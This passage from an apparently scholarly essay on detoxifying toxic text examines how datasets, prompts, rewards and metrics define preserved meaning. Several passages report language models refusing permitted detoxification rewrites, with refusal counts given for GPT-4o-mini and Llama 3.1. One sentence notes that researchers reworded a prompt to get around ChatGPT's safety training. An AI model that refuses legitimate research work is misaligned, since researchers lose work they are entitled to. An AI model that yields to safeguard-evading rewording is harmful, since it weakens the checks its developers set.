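3. For the rewrites that passed, workers answered the question "Does this text contain offenses or swear words?"

Three workers tried to rewrite each sentence, and three to five checked each answer. Workers were paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for answering "I can't rewrite the text" only if at least one other worker agreed. The collection cost $811.55. After setting aside 671 pairs for testing, Logacheva and colleagues had 11,939 toxic sentences with 19,766 paraphrases.

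The instructions determine much of what counts as meaning before any model is trained. The first task treats sounding offensive and meaning something as separate properties, which the content theorists dispute. The second requires a yes or no answer, without specifying whether "the same" covers the claim, the attitude or the act. A worker who thinks of meaning as information will accept "person" for "moron", while one who thinks the contempt is part of the meaning should reject nearly every successful rewrite. The second worker would then disagree with the other checkers and have little effect on the result.

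The *ParaDetox* form let workers indicate that removing the offence would change a sentence's meaning, and such sentences were left out of the collection if no one produced an acceptable rewrite. This was a sensible way to get clean data, but a model that learns from *ParaDetox* is trained only on sentences that people thought could be made inoffensive without changing their meaning. It will still produce an output when given a sentence for which that is impossible.

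The workers mostly made small changes, averaging 1.36 per sentence. Removing or replacing a common swear word accounted for about 28% of the edits to Reddit sentences and 22% on Twitter, but only 3% in the Jigsaw comments, which were also the hardest to rewrite. Some workers also replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms, though no one had asked them to, and a model can learn to do the same from their rewrites.

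Other changes show how loosely people judged whether two messages meant the same thing. "Now i feel like an a\*s" became "now i feel bad", which turns embarrassment into a general low mood. But the person who rewrote "dude ham sandwich is the good sh\*t" as "The ham sandwich, buddy, is the bomb" understood that the enthusiasm mattered most and found a polite way to express it, which no system that only deletes words could do.

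BART, trained on these pairs, produced the "not good" rewrite in the table at the start. By the automatic scores, about 1,000 pairs were enough for a good result. El Attar and colleagues print a German pair from a later collection in which the neutral word replaces a slur for Black people, giving "Not a single black person in sight." A model trained on this pair is shown the simple swap from the section on neutral counterparts as a correct answer.

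### Pairs written by a language model

Reading abuse is slow, unpleasant work for paid workers, so researchers began giving it to chatbots. In *DetoxLLM: A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) had ChatGPT write polite versions of toxic messages and toxic versions of polite ones. ChatGPT's safety training discouraged this, so they worded the request to get around it. They then trained a smaller model on the results to explain what was toxic about a message before rewriting it.

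Explaining first made the rewrites less toxic but also less similar to the originals. Khondaker and colleagues preferred this version because they considered removing the toxicity more important than avoiding a few alterations. A user who wanted to be quoted accurately might disagree.

DetoxLLM also had a second program that compared the rewrite with the original and warned the user if the meaning seemed to have changed. In a test that included both messages people had been able to detoxify and messages they hadn't, the program was right about 83% of the time. That is far from perfect, but it is much better than giving no warning, as CondBERT did when it turned an insult into a compliment.

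Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, gave all three of the *ParaDetox* tasks to one model, GPT-4o-mini. They first repeated the original project using the same toxic sentences. A model trained on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites wrote more fluently than one trained on the human rewrites, but its output was less close to the original sentences. They then used the method to build *ParaDeHate*, a collection of rewritten hate speech.

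Their prompt asked for a neutral version that preserved the "core meaning and intent". They illustrate the tasks with an insult, "Don't you have a brain?", which becomes a polite request, "Could you please consider a different perspective?" The rewrite works rather well if the writer wanted someone to think again, but it preserves nothing of the intent if the writer wanted to humiliate them. Because the prompt says "core", a rewrite can meet the instruction by keeping only the more respectable intent.

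Yuan and colleagues started with 11,905 hateful posts. GPT-4o-mini failed to rewrite 4,103 of them, mostly or entirely because it refused, and a second prompt produced rewrites for 474 of those. The final collection has 8,276 pairs, one for every post the model rewrote, so if the figures are complete, the model's checks on its own work rejected nothing. Human checkers rejected a large share of the *ParaDetox* workers' attempts, and it seems unlikely that GPT-4o-mini was so much better that all of its rewrites deserved to pass.

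The posts missing because the model refused to rewrite them are also a problem. Yuan and colleagues suggest that they may be meaningless or impossible to detoxify, and compare them to the sentences that the human workers couldn't rewrite. But the workers were judging the sentences, whereas a model's refusal depends heavily on its company's safety training. In a small trial with 20 toxic texts, GPT-4o complied with 70% of the requests and GPT-4o-mini with 80%.

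### A prompt with conflicting orders

Someone with access to a capable language model can now instruct it to detoxify a message without first training it for the task. They then have to define in the prompt what counts as toxic and what counts as meaning, and the two definitions may conflict.

In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) begin their prompt by telling the model to remove or neutralise all toxic content. Their list of such content includes insults, threats and hatred, but also "biases", "impolite expressions" and "politically sensitive material". The prompt ends with an instruction to preserve "the original viewpoint and emotional tone".

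A model can obey both orders when it rewrites a rude remark about a sandwich. The orders conflict when a wizard writes, "The Ministry of Magic is persecuting muggle-borns, and we should throw the Minister out." This contains no insult or slur, but it is plainly political and probably sensitive, so the model should remove it under the first order. It is also the writer's viewpoint, which the model should keep under the last order. Changing it to "Some people have concerns about the Ministry" would satisfy the first order but lose the writer's viewpoint, while leaving it alone would violate the first order. The prompt doesn't define "politically sensitive" or specify which order has priority, so the model has to decide.

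The same conflict arises in messages that aren't political. Hatred is the emotional tone of a hateful message, so no rewrite can both remove the hatred and preserve the tone. Removing "biases" is also a problem, because a biased opinion is still a viewpoint. A model that changes "Boches can't be trusted" to "Some people can't be trusted" removes the bias by changing the opinion the writer expressed.

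A longer version of the prompt includes five worked examples, which suggest that the writer's viewpoint is usually lost. In one, the writer complains that the Catholic church welcomes an unrepentant serial rapist more warmly than a gay person who has married. Yu and colleagues' model answer is "The church is full of unrighteous people." The original accuses the church, as an institution, of having its priorities wrong. The answer drops the comparison, the institution's conduct and gay marriage. It instead condemns the people in the church, which a churchgoer could reasonably find more insulting than the original.

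In another example, someone addresses "you bigots and native trashing racists" and objects to their conclusions "about us". The model answer begins "Before some racists go on a judging spree". It keeps the accusation of racism, but the writer no longer addresses the accused or identifies as one of the people they have attacked. A third example turns a question about why people vote for "stuff" that harms them into one about why they vote for bad leaders. A system trained on these examples will learn that "preserving the original meaning" permits quite large changes.

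### Training with rewards

Yu and colleagues also trained models, using a method that needs relatively few human rewrites. They began with a fifth of the *ParaDetox* training data, discarding pairs whose two sentences were too dissimilar. After learning from these, the model practised on toxic sentences without seeing any correct answers. For each one it produced several rewrites, and a formula scored each rewrite:

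R = λ × NonToxic(rewrite) + Sim(original, rewrite).

NonToxic is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the rewrite is harmless, and Sim is another model's estimate of how close the two sentences are in meaning. The number λ sets how much NonToxic counts relative to Sim. Training uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that subtracts the group's average reward from each rewrite's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. It then makes the above-average rewrites more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty stops the model from changing too much from its starting point.

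The choice of λ, which the sender never learns about, can decide which rewrite the system picks. Suppose the model offers two rewrites of "your types of examples are idiotic", with invented scores. "Your examples are not good" scores 0.95 for non-toxicity and 0.70 for similarity, while "Your examples are stupid" scores 0.40 and 0.95. With λ at 1, the polite version wins by 1.65 to 1.35. With λ at 0.25, the ruder one wins by 1.05 to about 0.94.

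Training also reduced refusals. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, refused 278 of 671 test sentences when Yu and colleagues simply prompted it, and 213 when they added the five examples. Training with rewards alone reduced refusals to 99, and they report none for the version trained on human rewrites first. That version also beat the human rewrites on the usual joint score, a result that reflects the limits of the score as much as the quality of the model.

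### Rewriting whole arguments

Making an argument in an online debate more appropriate often takes more than changing a word. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, trained a language model to rewrite complete arguments. The task was to make each argument more appropriate while preserving its content "as much as possible". Like Yu and colleagues, they used a reward that balanced similarity to the original against a classifier's output, which here measured appropriateness.

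In *Polite with AI*, an article from L3S, the German research centre where he works, Timon Ziegenbein explains that making an argument more objective and polite requires changing its content as well as its style, so the system may add or remove material. This description is more candid than those in most detoxification papers.

If someone writes, "Anyone who wants school uniforms is brain-dead. End of story," a program could turn this into "I disagree with people who want school uniforms", which is polite but isn't an argument. To make it one, the program would have to supply a reason, perhaps that uniforms are expensive. That might improve the debate, but the writer never mentioned money and may not care about it. Adding content can therefore attribute opinions to people that they don't hold, though a program that only removes content can also misrepresent them by leaving out something they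 meant.

The researchers accept that removing very short or highly inappropriate arguments might make more sense than rewriting them. This seems right for the remark about uniforms, which contains only an opinion and an insult.

More recent work tries to change less of the message. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to edit an argument more as a person would, rather than rewrite it from scratch. After several rounds of editing, the arguments are nearly as appropriate as full rewrites. Writers can also check separate edits more easily, and could in principle accept some and reject others.

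### How well current systems do

The strongest evidence that simple methods are still useful comes from Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (Alimova, Monogov and colleagues, 2026) compared word deletion with several commercial language models on two sets of sentences. The figures are joint scores, which multiply non-toxicity, similarity and fluency, so a perfect score is 1.

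| Method | Competition sentences | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.825 | 0.854 |
| Tatoxa | 0.695 | 0.680 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| Word deletion | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.562 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.539 | 0.642 |

On the competition sentences, deleting words that appear on a list beat both Claude and GPT-5. Alimova and colleagues conclude that commercial models still don't handle the task effectively and that deletion is a strong baseline. Their second set supports this less well, since all four commercial models beat deletion there, though DeepSeek did so narrowly. Deletion also has a built-in advantage, because a sentence with one word missing stays very similar to the original. When Tatar speakers wrote the correct answers for the second set, they made no change other than deleting words in 60 of 701 cases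 and rewrote at least part of the sentence in the rest.

The commercial models usually removed the toxicity but changed too much of the rest of the message. Alimova and colleagues suspect that the models don't know Tatar well enough, especially its slang. Newer and stronger models have appeared since, so these results are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now, or to how well systems handle English.

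The prompt may be partly to blame. The instructions are to make minimal changes, but the first example turns "What a foolish person you are!" into "You are mistaken!" (in translation), which replaces a judgement of someone's character with a claim about an error. The model is also instructed to return the shortest and emotionally closest phrase when a sentence consists only of swearing "with no meaning", so it has to preserve the emotion in words that the prompt treats as meaningless.

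Tatoxa, the researchers' own system, did best by choosing from many candidate rewrites. The researchers translated Russian pairs into Tatar, trained an open model on them, and used it to generate 180 candidates for each message. Two other models scored them for neutrality and similarity, and the system kept the one with the highest combined score. *AMEND* (2026) uses a related method in which several models with different roles propose complete rewrites, and separate critics each judge one quality before the system chooses.

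Results for Arabic with large commercial models look much better. In *AraDetox* (2026), three native speakers judged rewrites by Gemini and GPT models in standard Arabic and three dialects. Gemini scored about 92 or 93% for removing the offence and between 89 and 93% for preserving the meaning. The GPT model scored about 87% for removing the offence and between 86 and 92% for preserving the meaning.

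But the judges also looked for new content, and found it in 12 to 18% of Gemini's rewrites and in about 24% of the GPT model's rewrites in dialect. *AraDetox* suggests that the additions generally supplement the original without changing its core meaning. That may be true for a reader who wants the gist, but a rewrite that keeps the whole message and adds a sentence still contains something the sender didn't say.

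## How meaning preservation is scored

Paying native speakers to read every rewrite is expensive, so most comparisons of detoxification systems use automatic scores. The usual one is the joint score from the Tatar comparison, which multiplies scores for non-toxicity, similarity and fluency.

### The three measurements

Logacheva and colleagues used a typical setup. One classifier, trained on online comments, labelled each rewrite toxic or non-toxic. Another, trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable English, labelled it fluent or not fluent. Neither classifier requires the original message as input.

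The similarity measurement does, and it relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model produces for a text. Texts on similar subjects tend to get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. If u is the arrow for the original and v is the arrow for the rewrite, their cosine similarity is

S = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

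which is the cosine of the angle between them. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts usually score much lower.

For n test sentences, with non-toxicity N, similarity S and fluency F for each sentence i, the joint score is

J = (1/n) Σ Nᵢ × Sᵢ × Fᵢ.

Multiplying the three scores makes it hard for a program to offset a failure on one with high scores on the others. If the scores were averaged, a program that left an insult unchanged could score 0 for non-toxicity and still get two thirds of the maximum score, because a copy gets full marks for similarity and may get full marks for fluency.

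*HF_Detox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Farid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of detoxifying "You're so stupid, I can't believe anyone listens to you" into "I think your idea might need more clarity." The table compares this version with three alternatives, using invented scores.

| Output | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, unchanged | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
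| "I can't believe anyone listens to you." | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| "I think your idea might need more clarity." | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| "You're so smart, I can't believe anyone doubts you." | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

A system that earned the last three products on three test messages would have a joint score of about 0.60, and the highest of the three would be for turning an insult into a compliment. Farid and colleagues' own version scores poorly, arguably rightly, because it replaces a claim about a person with one about an idea, contempt with mild goodwill, and an insult with advice.

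### Opposites with similar embeddings

The score of 0.80 for the compliment is invented but plausible. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that embedding similarity mostly reflects a text's topic. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" contradict each other, but their embeddings can be close because both sentences are about the colour of a horse.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a more extreme example, a long sentence about research grants that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98. One negation has little effect on the score for a sentence that long, and changing a word in a short insult would probably affect it more. But detoxification systems do sometimes reverse the meaning, as when CondBERT changed "idiotic" to "very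 interesting".

Some researchers add a second check, using a model that classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) used both methods to test a system that tones down emotive text. In the system's "balanced" mode, the average similarity was 0.846 and 95.1% of pairs passed the "follows from" test. In its "cool" mode, which added supplementary text, the average similarity was only slightly lower, at 0.827, but just 27.8% of pairs passed. Very few pairs in either mode were contradictory.

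The same study found almost no correlation between how much emotional stimulation the system removed and how similar the rewrite was to the original. It concluded that a system can calm a text without sacrificing its meaning. The similarity score may instead be insensitive to emotion, in which case it would stay high even when the removed feelings were part of what the writer meant.

### Similarity to an offensive original

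Only a rewrite identical to the original is certain to get the highest similarity score. When a program replaces "mudblood" with "muggle-born", the score may fall because the contempt is gone, which penalizes the program for removing what it was meant to remove. If the score doesn't fall, the measure leaves contempt out of the meaning, which every content theorist would dispute.

Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their tests of MaRCo. They used BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words in context, and they note that it can't measure only how well the non-toxic content is preserved. CondBERT had the highest BERTScore on all three of their collections, but its output was sometimes similar to the original because it hadn't removed the offence. Given a racist joke about having no time "to pick all that cotton", it returned the sentence unchanged.

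ParaGeDi's BERTScore averaged about 0.93 on the collection of everyday slights, although it changed one of them, the complaint about "so many black people around", to "I've been living here for a long time." *Detoxifying Toxic Communication* (2026) reports the same average, 0.930, for a different system and concludes that the system consistently kept the intended meaning. BERTScores from different set-ups aren't strictly comparable, but an average of 0.93 is clearly not enough to show that a system consistently keeps the meaning.

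One remedy is to tell the evaluating model which change of style was requested, so that it can disregard that change and look for others. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) tested this on 500 examples that combined large changes of style with errors in content. Many ordinary similarity measures showed no correlation with human judgement on these examples, and the study concludes that measures need to take the requested change into account. This should help catch a program that removes an expletive but also changes a date. It helps less with slurs, because someone still has to decide whether the contempt they express is part of the style or the content.

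Another remedy is to compare the system's rewrite with one written by a person. The score then depends on what that person chose to keep, so a system that makes a different but equally reasonable choice scores lower.

### The TextDetox competitions

PAN, which organises research competitions in text analysis, ran a detoxification contest called TextDetox in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 contest covered English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. The 2025 contest added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

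The table gives average joint scores. The scoring rules changed between the two years, so the columns can't be used to measure progress.

| | 2024, nine languages | 2025, same nine | 2025, six new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best team, automatic score | SmurfCat, 0.523 | ducanhhbtt, 0.685 | ducanhhbtt, 0.643 |
| Human rewrites, automatic score | 0.608 | 0.854 | 0.847 |
| Unchanged copy, automatic score | 0.126 | 0.475 | 0.482 |
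| Judges | Crowd workers | Language model | Language model |
| Judges' best team | SomethingAwful, 0.774 | MetaDetox, 0.812 | adugeen, 0.722 |
| Human rewrites, judges' score | 0.851 | 0.822 | 0.783 |

In *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024) define the task as keeping the content "as much as required for the task", which doesn't specify how much must be kept. They chose messages with vulgar or profane language and meant to exclude hateful ones that directly insulted people or groups. A high score in this contest is therefore little evidence of how well a system handles slurs.

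The 2024 automatic score measured fluency with ChrF, which counts the short sequences of characters that a rewrite shares with a human version. A good rewrite can therefore score low because it uses different words. In English, the team cake scored 0.408 automatically, below the 0.447 for simply deleting words, but crowd workers gave it 0.907, the highest English score and slightly above the human rewrites. SomethingAwful, which the crowd workers ranked first overall, came only sixth among the teams in the automatic ranking.

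Some teams also tailored their systems to the automatic score. SmurfCat generated several candidate rewrites and chose between them using models for toxicity and similarity, two of the things the contest measured. Its automatic score probably overstated the quality of its rewrites, though crowd workers still ranked it second.

Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* that the organisers revised all three measurements for 2025. Similarity became a weighted average of a rewrite's similarity to the toxic original and to a human rewrite. A rewrite scored zero for non-toxicity if the classifier rated it more toxic than the original, and full marks if less toxic than the human rewrite. For fluency, the organisers replaced ChrF with XCOMET-lite, a model designed to evaluate translations, which takes the original, the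 rewrite and the human rewrite together as input.

Programs that left messages unchanged did surprisingly well on the new score. In English, unchanged copies of toxic messages averaged 0.533 for non-toxicity. In Amharic, copying every message gave a joint score of 0.461, while GPT-4's rewrites scored 0.412. The score for the human rewrites was also inflated, because part of it came from comparing them with themselves, so it means little that no team beat them on the automatic score.

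A version of Llama 3.1 trained on human ratings from earlier contests judged the 2025 entries. It compared the toxicity of each rewrite with that of the original and gave half marks for a tie, so an unchanged copy scored 0.5 for non-toxicity and 1 for similarity. Its similarity scores could also differ sharply from those based on embeddings. OpenAI's o3-mini, which the organisers entered for comparison, had one of the lowest embedding-based similarity scores in English, 0.768. The judge rated almost all of o3-mini's rewrites as having the same meaning as the originals, giving it a score of 0.995, and o3-mini tied for first place in English.

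Like *ParaDetox*, both contests left out sentences that seemed impossible to detoxify. For the Japanese data, a native speaker considered 3,488 sentences and rewrote 600. Most of the others were left out because they were toxic throughout. For French, a language model filtered the candidates first and rejected about half of the most toxic ones in one source. A system's score therefore shows how well it handles messages already judged suitable for rewriting.

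PAN did not continue the contest in 2026. PAN's *Shared Tasks* lists five topics for that year, including plagiarism and the detection of AI-generated text, but not detoxification.

### Agreement with human judges

In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) tested how closely each automatic measure followed human ratings. They took 16,600 pairs of toxic messages and rewrites from the 2024 contest, which crowd workers had already rated, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each measure and the workers' ratings. The correlation is 1 when both put the rewrites in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

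The 2024 joint score did worst of the three versions compared in all nine languages. ChrF had almost no correlation with people's judgements of fluency in five languages, including English. The revised score did best in five languages. In the other four, the best version combined only XCOMET-lite and the toxicity classifier, without the separate similarity measurement.

Protasov and colleagues were surprised that, in five languages, similarity to the toxic original matched people's judgements of meaning better than measures that used a human rewrite. They suggest that the workers may have favoured rewrites that stayed close to the original wording, and they worry that this penalises good paraphrases. But the workers were asked only whether the original and the rewrite in front of them meant the same, and they never saw the human rewrite, so it is not surprising that their judgements matched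 similarity to the original more closely.

Language models were not reliably better judges. On meaning, the mixed similarity measure beat all six general-purpose models in six of the nine languages, though a small model trained on human ratings did well in most of them. On the Russian sentences from the 2024 contest, nearly all the language models judged toxicity better than the revised classifier score, but on a separate Russian collection the classifier score beat both models tested. *AMEND* adds that language models used as judges often prefer longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they wrote themselves.

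Protasov and colleagues' prompt for these judges shows how much "the same meaning" depends on who writes the question. It asks whether two texts mean the same and gives two worked examples. "Why do you behave like an a\*\*hole?" and "Why do you act so bad?" count as the same, so losing the contempt evidently doesn't matter there. A sentence calling a political party a gang of idiots and "They just dont know their stuff" count as different, but the prompt doesn't specify whether that is because the second text leaves out the party, leaves out the gang or softens the criticism.

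A better correlation with the crowd workers' judgments is useful, but it doesn't show what they were measuring. Like the *ParaDetox* checkers, they could answer only yes or no. The 2024 instructions include a message that begins "still standing up for your lying crazy leader" and a rewrite that begins "still defending their lying and selfish leader". The rewrite keeps most of the criticism of the leader, but it changes "your" to "their", so the writer is now talking about the leader's supporters instead of confronting one of them. A worker who notices this can report it only by rejecting the whole rewrite.

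### Which parts of the meaning the scores test

The table shows what each measurement can reveal about the claim, the attitude and the act.

| Measurement | Claim | Attitude | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | Not tested | Lower marks if hostility remains | Lower marks if an insult or threat remains |
| Embedding similarity | Tested roughly, and can miss a reversal | Hardly tested | Not tested |
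| Fluency classifier | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| "Do these sentences mean the same?" | Tested | Depends on the rater | Depends on the rater |

The benchmarks mainly test whether a rewrite keeps the original claim, and the automatic ones do so loosely. They reward a system for removing a hostile attitude or an insult but rarely check what replaced it. A rewrite could turn the writer's anger into indifference, disappointment or delight and still pass the classifier.

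The French data for the 2025 contest is rare evidence of how rewriting changes the attitude a text expresses. A language model rated the 600 human rewrites on a five-point scale. It found the same content in only 10.8%, a slight change of tone in 61.6%, and reduced emotional intensity in 24.3%. Dementieva and colleagues describe this as strong preservation of content, which is fair if content means the claim, but by the same ratings nearly nine in ten rewrites changed at least the tone.

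*AraDetox* comes closer to testing whether a rewrite preserves what the post was meant to do. Its judges read rewrites of 300 posts, 30 from each of ten collections, and decided whether each kept the "main meaning and communicative intent". But they gave a single yes-or-no answer for both meaning and intent. If a post was meant to humiliate someone and the rewrite politely disagrees with him, it may keep the claim but lose the intent. A judge who says yes has presumably decided that the humiliation wasn't part of the intent, or wasn't worth keeping.

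### Asking writers and readers

A fuller evaluation would begin by asking each writer, before they see a rewrite, what they were claiming, how they felt and about whom, and what they wanted the message to do. They would then read the rewrite and answer two questions: "Is this what you meant?" and "Would you send this instead?" The questions need to be separate because someone who has calmed down may prefer a politer message while knowing that it isn't what they meant. The man who wrote "You're so stupid" might be happy to send "I think your idea might need more clarity" instead, but that wouldn't show that the rewrite kept his meaning.

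On Jeshion's account, people can express contempt without knowing it, so the evaluation needs readers as well as writers to judge what a message conveys. One group would read the original with the surrounding conversation, and another would read the rewrite in the same setting. Nobody would see both, because readers who have seen the original can fill in what the rewrite leaves out. Each reader would say what the author believes, what the author feels and towards whom, and whether the author is insulting, warning, complaining or joking. For messages about a group, some of the readers should belong to it, since they may notice derogation that others miss.

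Readers will disagree about the originals too, so researchers could give each original to two separate groups and measure how much their answers differ. If 80% of one group and 74% of the other think the author is joking, 76% for the rewrite is no cause for concern, but 20% is. Researchers could also include a few rewrites that deliberately reverse the author's view, to check that the questions detect changes in meaning that embeddings can miss.

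This would cost much more than running three programs, and it couldn't use most existing benchmarks, which consist of old posts by people the researchers can't contact. Volunteers would have to supply messages they had recently written, and the most abusive writers would probably be the least willing to do so. But a few hundred messages would be enough to check whether writers are more likely to recognise a rewrite as their own when its joint score is high.

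The scores for claim, attitude and act should also stay separate, not be multiplied together. Most people would want the contempt removed from Draco's message, so a low attitude score there would be good. For a furious complaint about a hospital, the same score would mean that the hospital's managers would not learn how angry the patient is.

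## Speech whose offence cannot be lifted out

Better training and better scores help only if a message has an acceptable version. When Logacheva and colleagues gave crowd workers 21,000 toxic sentences for *ParaDetox*, 8,390 of them, or 40%, ended up with no paraphrase that passed the checks. The share was 29% for Reddit, 34% for Twitter and 56% for the Jigsaw comments. Workers tried and failed to rewrite some of these sentences, and for others they chose "I can't rewrite the text". The project also released about 12,000 samples that workers had marked as impossible, which is more than 8,390 presumably because one worker could sometimes rewrite a sentence that another could not.

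Workers who gave up on rewriting a sentence could choose a reason: the text was meaningless, it wasn't offensive, or removing the offence would change its meaning. Logacheva and colleagues print 33 sentences that nobody managed to rewrite, 11 for each reason. Of the 11 listed for the last reason, some contain only abuse. Others pass judgement on somebody, such as "xman is either an idiot or a psychopath or maybe both." Others attack a group, such as one claiming that feminists can't be good mothers or wives.

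A few of the 11 sentences look easier to rewrite than the workers thought. "As anyone with half a brain would do" could become "as any sensible person would do", which keeps the hint that people who disagree aren't sensible. Workers were paid two cents for a page of five sentences, so "can't rewrite" may sometimes mean only that nobody thought of a good answer for the money. The sentence about feminists is harder to rewrite.

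### Offensive claims in clean words

One worker changed "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty" to "Some people no longer believe in national sovereignty", and the checkers accepted it because removing the insult left the main claim intact. Nobody could rewrite "they simply are too stupid to do otherwise", where the insult is the main claim.

The sentence about feminists contains no insulting word to remove, so the theories of slurs don't help here, and a more respectful version would still derogate the same women. "Some feminists find family life difficult" derogates nobody, but something like it is true of every group, and the writer probably wouldn't have bothered to post it. "Feminists often struggle as mothers" falls in between, and it is less insulting than the original only because it claims less.

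Automatic classifiers often miss derogatory speech that is politely worded. Oh and Downey (2024), in *Does Algorithmic Content Moderation Promote Democratic Discourse?*, distinguish incivility, a matter of style, from intolerance, which denies other people equal standing as citizens. They tested Perspective API, a Google program that many websites have used to score comments for toxicity, on millions of tweets about abortion from Ireland and the United States. It detected intolerance largely through slurs and openly hateful words, and missed many misogynistic, homophobic and transphobic tweets that used humour or civil, quasi-intellectual language. A rewriter trained to satisfy such a classifier could therefore be rewarded for producing a respectfully worded version of the sentence about feminists.

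Some researchers don't try to rewrite such messages. In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed hate speech and attacks on groups from a Chinese collection before they began, because they considered these unsuitable for rewriting.

Accusations are easier to rewrite. Logacheva and colleagues give "I've finally understood that wiki is nothing but a bunch of American racists" as an example of a message whose content is offensive. It could become "I've come to think that racism is common among Wikipedia's American editors." The editors still won't like it, but it criticises what they believe and do, and they can ask for evidence. The rewrite loses the exaggeration and some of the disgust but keeps most of the complaint.

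The best a program can do with the sentence about feminists is probably to return it to the writer and explain the problem. He may have meant something narrower, such as "I think small children need a parent at home," but the program shouldn't substitute that without asking him. If he says that is what he meant, the new sentence expresses his view and can be published.

### Quoted abuse

Suppose Hermione writes to a teacher, "Draco called me a mudblood in front of the whole class." A program that replaces the slur produces "Draco called me muggle-born in front of the whole class", and the teacher may wonder why she is complaining. The new sentence is also false, since Draco didn't use that word. Even if the two words are synonyms, as some theories hold, the replacement changes Hermione's claim, because she was reporting the word Draco used.

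Threats raise the same problem. A model that has learned the *ParaDetox* workers' habit of softening words like "murder" might turn "He said he would murder me" into "He said he would hurt me." A police officer could reasonably treat the two reports differently.

*The harms of non-derogatory uses of slurs and the Potential Normalization Argument* (Zeman, 2025) lists other people who may need the exact words. To reach the right verdict in a case of verbal aggression, a jury may have to know precisely what the defendant said. A journalist may need the words to report an incident fully, and a teacher may need them to explain what slurs do.

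A slur can hurt even inside quotation marks. The philosophers Alba Moreno Zurita and Eduardo Pérez-Navarro, whose argument Zeman examines, urge extreme caution with any use of a slur, since even a well-meant one could make derogation seem more normal. Zeman also cites experiments in which people saw a slur printed alone or flashed too briefly for them to notice. A review of this research concluded that merely mentioning a slur can prime harmful associations, much as using it does.

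These experiments are a good reason not to show Hermione's complaint to the whole school, but a weaker reason to alter the teacher's copy. The participants weren't members of the group the slur targets, and they weren't trying to find out what had happened to somebody. They also saw the word alone on a screen, whereas a complaint about the word at least makes clear that the writer objects to it.

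The best solution is to give the full text to whoever has to judge Draco's conduct and a censored version to other readers. The censored version can read "Draco called me a 'mudbl\*\*d'", which identifies the word and keeps the quotation marks to show that it was Draco's. A placeholder such as "[slur for muggle-borns]" is gentler but less informative, because slurs for the same group can differ greatly in force.

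### Reclaimed slurs

In the last Harry Potter novel, Hermione calls herself "Mudblood, and proud of it". Replacing "Mudblood" with the neutral term "Muggle-born" would keep her pride in her birth but lose her defiance of a word that people had used to humiliate her.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) adopts Jeshion's distinction between pride reclamation, which expresses dignity in belonging to a group, and insular reclamation, which expresses camaraderie among its members. A muggle-born who greets her friends with "Morning, mudbloods" is doing something closer to insular reclamation. The greeting is friendly partly because an outsider couldn't safely say it, and because everyone present knows what it is like to be insulted with the word. "Morning, muggle-borns" doesn't express that bond, because anybody can say it, and it sounds too formal for a greeting between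 friends.

A program has to recognise a reclaimed slur before it can leave it alone. Chance and colleagues asked 21 people from the relevant communities to label social media posts containing the N-word, the B-word or the F-word (here the slur for gay men), with 100 posts for each. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was only 0.21 for the B-word, 0.15 for the F-word and 0.06 for the N-word. The annotators came from networks for AI researchers, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that they represent their communities. They didn't know who had written a post or to whom, and they often disagreed, even though they were probably better placed than most readers to recognise a reclaimed use.

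The annotators also said whether they would report each post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. For the N-word and the F-word, Perspective API's scores were closer to the answers that assumed an outsider had written the post. A rewriter that relied on those scores would tend to treat posts by members of the group as abuse from outsiders.

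In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems on the same 300 posts. Some systems classified each use of a slur as reclaimed or derogatory. For the others, Chance and Chang inferred the answer from whether the system flagged the post as harmful. They measured agreement with the majority of annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is also 0 at chance level and is negative when agreement is worse than chance. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. For the N-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3, scored 0.04.

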